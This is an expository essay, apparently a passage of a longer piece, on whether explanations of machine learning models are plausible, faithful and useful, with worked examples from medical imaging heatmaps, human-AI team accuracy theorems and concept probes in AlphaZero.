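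Jin, Li and Hamarneh tested whether this happens with real heatmaps, again using the brain tumour networks. They applied 16 explanation methods to 370 predictions, made by five networks on the same 74 scans. They counted an explanation as misleading if it was highly plausible while the network gave a low probability to the correct label. Methods with higher average plausibility produced a higher percentage of misleading explanations, and the correlation was strong.

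This result follows partly from how the measure is defined. A method that outlined the tumour in every scan would have the highest possible plausibility, and all of its explanations of wrong predictions would be misleading. One that marked random pixels would score low on plausibility and rarely mislead. To be plausible without misleading, a method would have to mark the tumour when the network is right and something less convincing when it is wrong. The strong correlation suggests that the 16 methods mostly did not do this.

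The 16 methods also differed in faithfulness, which Jin, Li and Hamarneh acknowledge could affect the result. Five of them, including LIME and SmoothGrad, had similar and relatively high faithfulness. These five showed the same tendency, but they are too few for a statistical test.

A perfectly faithful method would probably not put an end to misleading explanations. Jin, Li and Hamarneh describe a wrong conclusion with plausible reasons as logically invalid, because a valid deduction from true premises can't have a false conclusion. But a diagnosis is rarely a deduction. For example, a white patch in the lung is good evidence of pneumonia, though some patients with such a patch have a scar instead. A network that relied on the patch would be wrong about those patients for a sensible reason. A faithful heatmap would show that reason, so it would be misleading by the definition above even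 though it described the network correctly. Jin, Li and Hamarneh also expect that improving faithfulness alone may not be enough to reduce misleading explanations, and they propose measuring the two separately.

### When a person and a model do better together

The best case for explanations in medicine is that a doctor with a model might do better than either alone. Jin, Li and Hamarneh prove two theorems about when this can happen. Call the model's accuracy m and the person's accuracy h. Let a_r be the share of the model's right answers that the person accepts, and a_w the share of its wrong answers that she accepts. When she rejects an answer, she gives her own. The accuracy of the team is then:

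t = m · a_r + h · [m · (1 − a_r) + (1 − m) · (1 − a_w)]

The first term covers cases in which she accepts a right answer from the model. The brackets contain the share of cases in which she rejects the model's answer, and she is right in a fraction h of those.

The first theorem covers plausibility that is unrelated to correctness. People then accept right and wrong answers equally often, so a_r and a_w have the same value, a, and the formula shrinks to:

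t = a · m + (1 − a) · h

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can't exceed the larger one. With m = 0.8 and h = 0.7, the team's accuracy is 0.75 if the person accepts half of the model's answers and 0.79 if she accepts 90 per cent. More persuasive heatmaps can raise it to at most 0.8, when she accepts every answer and the team does no better than the model alone.

Now suppose that the explanations help her to notice errors, so that she accepts 95 per cent of the right answers and only 40 per cent of the wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, this gives:

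| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts | 760 | 80 | 840 |
| She rejects | 40 | 120 | 160 |

She gets 112 of the 160 rejected cases right, or 70 per cent. The team is right in 760 + 112 = 872 cases, an accuracy of 0.872, which is higher than that of either the model or the person alone.

The second theorem gives the exact condition. When the model is more accurate than the person, the team beats both if:

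a_r > [h · (1 − m) / (m · (1 − h))] · a_w + (m − h) / (m · (1 − h))

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is (0.14 / 0.24) × 0.4 + 0.1 / 0.24 = 0.65. If she accepts 40 per cent of the wrong answers, she has to accept more than 65 per cent of the right ones. For a model with an accuracy of 0.95, the same calculation gives about 93 per cent. The more accurate the model is compared with the person, the more reliably she has to spot its errors for her involvement to help. If the two are equally accurate, she only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

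Jin, Li and Hamarneh ran simulations in which artificial people accepted answers according to a plausibility score. Teams did better than both of their members only where the second theorem allows it, and never when plausibility was unrelated to correctness. The simulations confirm the algebra, but they can't show that real doctors behave this way, because the artificial people followed the same assumptions as the theorems.

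Those assumptions leave a good deal out. A doctor either takes the model's answer or ignores it completely, whereas a real one might treat it as a second opinion. Her accuracy also stays at 70 per cent however hard the case is. Suppose instead that she is right about only 40 per cent of the cases that the model gets wrong, because they are hard for everyone, and about 77.5 per cent of the others. Her overall accuracy is still 70 per cent, but the team falls from 0.872 to 0.839:

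(760 + 40 × 0.775 + 120 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.839

The most important assumption is that only plausibility decides whether she accepts. Doctors often know when they are likely to be right. Suppose she feels sure in half of the cases and is right in 95 per cent of them, and is right in 45 per cent of the rest. Her average is still 70 per cent. The model is 80 per cent accurate in both halves. If she keeps her own answer when she feels sure and otherwise takes the model's, the team's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.875, without any explanation. The first theorem therefore shows that plausibility unrelated to correctness can't produce a gain, but a team that uses such explanations may still gain for other reasons.

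### Plausibility as a warning signal

Jin, Li and Hamarneh still see one use for plausibility. Instead of ranking explanation methods by their average plausibility score, they would test whether the score is higher when the prediction is right than when it is wrong. If it is, users could treat an implausible explanation as a warning that the prediction may be wrong. They compare this to uncertainty estimates, which also help users know when to be careful, and suggest that an explanation could also show where the doubt comes from.

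The pattern to look for depends on the purpose. A doctor checking diagnoses wants odd-looking explanations to accompany errors. A scientist hoping to learn from a model is more interested in correct predictions with unexpected reasons, but these reasons lower the method's average agreement with human annotations.

They also propose that developers keep the rate of misleading explanations below a set limit and report it to users, much as a drug's label lists its side effects. They suggest showing the model's second most likely answer with its own explanation, so that the user can compare the two. They call for user studies to test these proposals.

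A method could pass this test without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights punctuation marks when its answer is wrong, and this system would easily satisfy the second theorem. Jin, Li and Hamarneh therefore require a separate test of faithfulness. To count misleading explanations, an evaluator needs to know which predictions were wrong and which explanations people find convincing, and human judgement is the right source for the latter.

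## When human and machine explanations agree, and what agreement shows

A person's rationale and a faithful explanation of a model often match. Suppose a radiologist points to a white patch in a lung as a sign of pneumonia. If an engineer blurs the patch and the model's pneumonia score falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the patch belongs in both explanations. Such agreement is unsurprising because people and models often work from the same X-rays, photographs and chessboards, but it is easy to conclude too much from it.

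### A common cause

Two radio-controlled clocks show the same time because both receive the same signal. A repairer who compares them gets only a hint about whether one clock's hands are properly attached to its motor, and has to open that clock to find out.

In the X-ray case, the patch is the signal:

patch → radiologist's decision → her rationale

patch → model's decision → explanation of the model

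The radiologist's rationale and the explanation of the model can match because the patch is a cause of both, even though neither depends on the other. If developers retrain the model and it starts to use the hospital's metal letter, the correct explanation of the model changes, but the radiologist still points to the patch. Similarly, if she takes a course and starts to judge X-rays by the outline of the heart, her rationale changes without affecting the correct explanation of the model.

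If radiologists supplied the training labels, their past verdicts are a second link between the two, although labels don't convey the reasons behind them.

### Conditions that make agreement likely

Agreement is more likely when the person and the model have the same information. In chess, both have the full position, but in medicine they often have different information. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A doctor who mentions an irregular heart rhythm may have read it from the same trace that the model received. A doctor who notices a patient's grey pallor during an examination is using something the model never received, so no faithful explanation of the model could match her reason. Conversely, the networks that identified patients' race from X-rays used information that radiologists couldn't see.

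It also helps if the labels come from human judgement, as they do in emulation tasks, because a model that predicts people's judgements must respond to something correlated with them. But this condition is weak by itself. People also chose the labels for the ImageNet photographs, but the networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested mostly classified a cat with an elephant's skin by its skin.

What agreement shows depends on how many other features predict the label. One image classifier relied mostly on shape, as people do, once its training photographs no longer contained textures that predicted the label. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes a way to search for rival features when nobody knows what they are. A developer trains a model, marks the features it relied on most, trains another model with a penalty for relying on those,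 and repeats the process. If accuracy stays high for several rounds, the data support several different rules, and a person's rationale will probably match only some of them.

Finally, the explanation has to use terms available to both the person and the model. For example, a chess player can say that White has both bishops, and a network can represent that fact. Nobody has a word for the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues planted in photographs of dogs, so no annotator could have cited them as a reason.

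### Training a model to use human reasons

Developers can make agreement more likely by rewarding it during training. Ross's thesis includes a method from an earlier paper with Hughes and Doshi-Velez, "Right for the right reasons". An expert marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and training minimises:

penalty for wrong answers + λ × (sensitivity to marked parts)² + penalty for large weights

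The sensitivity is a gradient, and the number λ sets how strongly training punishes reliance on the marked parts.

Take two simple models that both give an X-ray a probability of 0.9 for pneumonia, which is the right answer. One uses only the metal letter, with a weight of 2.2, and the other uses only the patch, with the same weight. The expert has marked the letter as irrelevant. In Ross's formula, the sensitivity to the letter in the first model is 2.2 × (1 − 2 × 0.9) = −1.76. With λ = 1, and leaving out the penalty for large weights because it is equal for both, the totals are:

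| Model | Penalty for wrong answers | Penalty for using the letter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the letter | 0.11 | 3.10 | 3.21 |
| Uses the patch | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

Ordinary training would have no reason to prefer either model. With the added penalty, it favours the one that uses the patch.

Ross asks experts to mark irrelevant features because it is hard to say how large the gradient should be for a relevant one. Even a good model may have a small gradient for a relevant feature when it gives its answer a very high probability. Instead of deleting the marked features, he penalises the model for relying on them, since the experts' marks may be imprecise.

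This training can change what a model uses, but it doesn't test the explanation method. It assumes that the explanations describe the model's behaviour faithfully, and Ross says that constraining them should change that behaviour if they do. Suppose a model outputs 0.95 whenever the letter's brightness is above one half and 0.05 otherwise. A tiny change to a bright letter leaves the output at 0.95, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero. Erasing the letter still lowers the output to 0.05. A gradient heatmap would leave the letter blank, as the expert wanted, although the model depended on it completely.

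Better evidence comes from testing the model on data in which the unwanted feature no longer predicts the label. Ross reports that models trained with his method worked on test data with a different distribution from the training data, while models trained in the ordinary way did not. Such a result is evidence about the model because nobody has to look at a heatmap to get it.

Fel and colleagues (2022) reward agreement more directly in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. They compared 84 networks trained on ImageNet with data on which parts of a photograph people use to recognise an object. The more accurate networks tended to agree less with people. They then added a training term that pushes a network's gradient map towards maps collected from people. They report that this "harmonisation" improved both agreement and accuracy.

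The gain in accuracy suggests that the networks learned something useful, but the gain in agreement is harder to interpret because the training rewarded that same score. The same doubt applies to the chest X-ray networks that Baniecki and colleagues trained towards a mask.

Dix and colleagues go further and say that an expert's explanation may sometimes be treated as ground truth. They are discussing explanations that people give to a system to teach it, such as "this candidate, because of the PhD and the publications". Such an explanation is a reasonable target for what a model should learn, but it does not show what the model did learn. Dix and colleagues distinguish the two when they discuss people who reject a model's explanation. An expert who objects that a reason is wrong may not be denying that the model used it.

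Human reasons can also be too narrow to serve as general rules. Dix and colleagues point out that in another round of the same job search, the selectors might cite a candidate's industrial experience and grant income. A developer who turned the first explanation into a rule for every candidate would train the model to make decisions that the selectors would reject.

### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

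Chess offers a cleaner test of the common-cause account because DeepMind's AlphaZero reached a superhuman level by playing only against itself, without any human examples. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A search procedure then uses the network to examine possible continuations. Any human concept in the network must have come from the game itself.

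McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts with probes. A probe is a simple formula that tries to calculate a concept from the activity of the units in one layer of a network:

estimate = w1 × z1 + w2 × z2 + … + b

Each z is the activity of one unit. The researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to make the estimates as accurate as possible, without changing the network. They also penalise large weights, which keeps most weights at zero, so the probe can't do much calculation of its own.

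The concepts included mobility, threats and king safety, which the designers of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, had already written as formulas. McGrath and colleagues added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops. They typically fitted each probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others.

The researchers scored numerical concepts by r², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always giving the average. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, r² was above 0.75 in the middle of the trained network, according to a longer 2021 version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. For many concepts, probes did badly on the raw position or on an untrained network, so the information had become easy to read only because of what the network learned.

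People and AlphaZero separately learned to keep track of threats and checks. Both did so because the rules of chess make these things important for winning.

The match was partial, since probes could barely detect some concepts, many of them about pawns. Others, such as Stockfish's measure of threats, were easy to estimate from early layers but much harder from later ones. The network may have used these concepts and then discarded them, or it may have stored them in a form that a simple probe misses.

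Some of the mismatches had a clear cause. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. The estimate was too favourable to White in 12 of these positions, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches further when players are exchanging pieces, so its evaluation formula doesn't need to account for the capture, but AlphaZero's network has to look slightly ahead. An evaluator who used Stockfish as the ground truth would count these 12 estimates as errors, although they reflect something useful for AlphaZero's network to calculate.

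A probe can find information that the network never uses. McGrath and colleagues say they can't tell whether a probe has found a concept or something that usually accompanies it. They explain that an intervention would be difficult because removing the chance to capture a queen from a position changes other concepts too. Altering the activity inside the network avoids this problem, but it may put the network in a state that never occurs in play. The study is strong evidence that AlphaZero's network contains information about human concepts, but weaker evidence that those concepts explain a particular move.

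In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed a different chess network, a large transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers, but typically with only 50 to 65 per cent in the deepest layer they tested. They conclude that the network shifts towards "alien representations" as it chooses a move. That is possible, but concepts also fade in AlphaZero, and this network may simply have finished using them by that layer.

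Lomasov and colleagues also took probes trained on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. Accuracy for knight outposts (well-protected advanced squares) fell from 84 to 72 per cent. Their most accurate kind of probe lost between 4 and 11 percentage points on each of six concepts. The same chess concepts apply in both games, so agreement on familiar positions doesn't automatically extend to unfamiliar ones.

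### Chess knowledge that people did not have

If people and AlphaZero agree where they have learned the same things from the game, they should disagree where AlphaZero has learned more. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searches for that extra knowledge.

They began with AlphaZero's search, which produces a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. They looked for a pattern of internal activity, v, that was at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of a rejected one:

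v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

Reversing the inequality finds plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. Of the patterns that met these conditions, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to involve few units.

Many such patterns would be useless or already familiar to people. The researchers therefore kept a pattern only if another AI system got better at playing similar positions after seeing examples of it. They also discarded patterns that they could reconstruct from the network's activity on positions from human games. The 2023 preprint of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* describes how they amplified a pattern inside the network to check whether it influenced play.

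In one example, White has a queen and rooks aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero retreats its queen and slowly moves its forces to the other side of the board, which gives Black time to respond. According to Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero's plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to find AlphaZero's moves in a set of puzzles. They studied the moves it had chosen, and afterwards attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The preprint gives these scores:

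| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, and their average score rose from 24 to 46.5 per cent. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and the percentages look like fractions of about a dozen puzzles (5 out of 12 is 42 per cent). The fourth grandmaster's gain may be a single puzzle. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could also have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second set.

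The experiment shows a problem with using human explanations as ground truth. Suppose an explanation method correctly reports that AlphaZero moved its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. A grandmaster who had expected the rook capture would have marked that explanation as wrong before a lesson but might mark it as right afterward, even though AlphaZero, the move and the explanation had not changed.

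### How much a match should change one's mind

Most evaluators would accept that a match with a human rationale doesn't prove an explanation is faithful, but they may still regard it as some evidence of faithfulness. Whether it is evidence depends on how often an unfaithful method would produce the same match.

Suppose that an explanation method has a 50 per cent chance of being faithful. If it is faithful, its heatmap matches the human rationale for 70 per cent of photographs, because the model uses something else in the remaining 30 per cent. If it is unfaithful, it simply highlights the most prominent object, which matches the rationale 90 per cent of the time. In 200 such tests, one would expect:

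| | Matches | Does not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Unfaithful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Of the 160 matches, 70 come from a faithful method:

probability of faithfulness after a match = 70 / 160 = 0.44

The match has lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.44. A heatmap that doesn't match raises it to 30 / 40 = 0.75.

Other figures reverse the result. If unfaithful methods highlight random patches and match only 20 per cent of the time, a match raises the probability of faithfulness to 70 / (70 + 20) = 0.78. If the model uses the human features in 95 per cent of photographs, a match raises the probability even against the object-highlighting method, but only to 95 / (95 + 90) = 0.51. A match raises the probability only if faithful methods match more often than unfaithful ones, and leaves it unchanged if both match equally often. The starting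 probability of 50 per cent doesn't affect the direction of the change.

The evaluator therefore needs to know both how often the model uses what people use and how the explanation method behaves when it fails. A method could plausibly fail by tracing outlines, since Adebayo and colleagues found that some heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector.

### Comparing with people after checking the model

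It makes sense to find out what the model used by intervening on it before comparing that with what people use. An evaluator who compares first may see a convincing match and stop without testing the model.

Boggust and colleagues built a tool for the comparison, which they describe in *Shared Interest* (2022). It measures overlap in three ways. One is the familiar shared area divided by the combined area. The others divide the shared area by the human mask, which gives 60 / 120 = 0.5 for the heatmap of the bee, and by the highlight, which gives 60 / 100 = 0.6. A low figure for the mask and a high one for the highlight would suggest that the model needed only part of the insect. The tool combines these scores with whether the prediction was right, so that a user can sort thousands of cases and look at the odd ones first. Simplified to four groups, the cases suggest different things to investigate:

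| | The model used what people use | The model used something else |
|---|---|---|
| Right prediction | Acceptable grounds, at least on this input | A shortcut or new knowledge |
| Wrong prediction | The right evidence, misjudged | A distraction in the input |

These readings assume that the highlights are faithful.

A correct prediction made on unfamiliar grounds is the hardest case to interpret, because a shortcut and a discovery look alike. Ross describes a model that predicted lower risk for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the data was real, but it existed because hospitals had given patients with asthma more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed such care could have sent the most vulnerable patients home. AlphaZero's queen retreat also went against expert opinion, but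 in that case the experts could learn from it.

Expert surprise was the right reason to investigate in both cases, but it didn't show whether the experts or the model was mistaken. For the asthma rule, someone had to ask what would happen to these patients without the extra care. For the queen move, players could examine the continuations to see whether the move was sound. Both questions are about the world, but people needed a correct account of what the model was doing before they could ask them.

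Readers also need some knowledge of the task to learn from an explanation. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish three things that a person might understand: the correct answer for an input, f(x), the model's answer, g(x), and whether the model is wrong:

z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise

Explanation methods mostly derive their explanations from g. Suppose a model sorts stones into "dax" and "not dax" and labels one stone "dax" because of its stripes. A reader who has never heard of a dax can predict the model's answer for the next striped stone, but can't tell whether either answer is correct. Someone who knows that a dax is defined by its weight can see that the model may be making mistakes. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about people's intuitions, explanations can improve people's understanding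 of g but not of f or z.

Chen and colleagues also ran experiments in which they controlled the predictions and explanations. When participants could not use their intuition, they agreed with the predicted label more often. They were also more likely to agree when the explanation fitted their intuitions. Chen and colleagues say that these experiments support the theory but do not directly prove its theorems. The second result also shows a risk, because a misleading explanation that fitted people's intuitions would make them more likely to agree too.

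Chen and colleagues conclude that human intuitions are necessary for generating and evaluating explanations meant to help people decide. The intuitions in their theory are about the task, and help a reader judge whether stripes are a good reason to call a stone a dax. Whether the model relied on stripes is a fact about g, which the theory defines without reference to any person. Their conclusion therefore does not make human rationales ground truth for explanations of the model. Chen and colleagues also allow that intuitions can be wrong, as most chess players' intuitions would be about the queen retreat.

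People's concepts are also useful for wording an explanation. If an engineer has shown that a model relies on certain pixels, a doctor will learn more from "the white patch in the lower right lung" than from a list of coordinates. The engineer should check that the description fits, for example by moving the patch or changing its brightness. Sometimes no existing term fits well. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept behind the queen retreat as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that such labels oversimplify. They taught it to the grandmasters through example positions instead.
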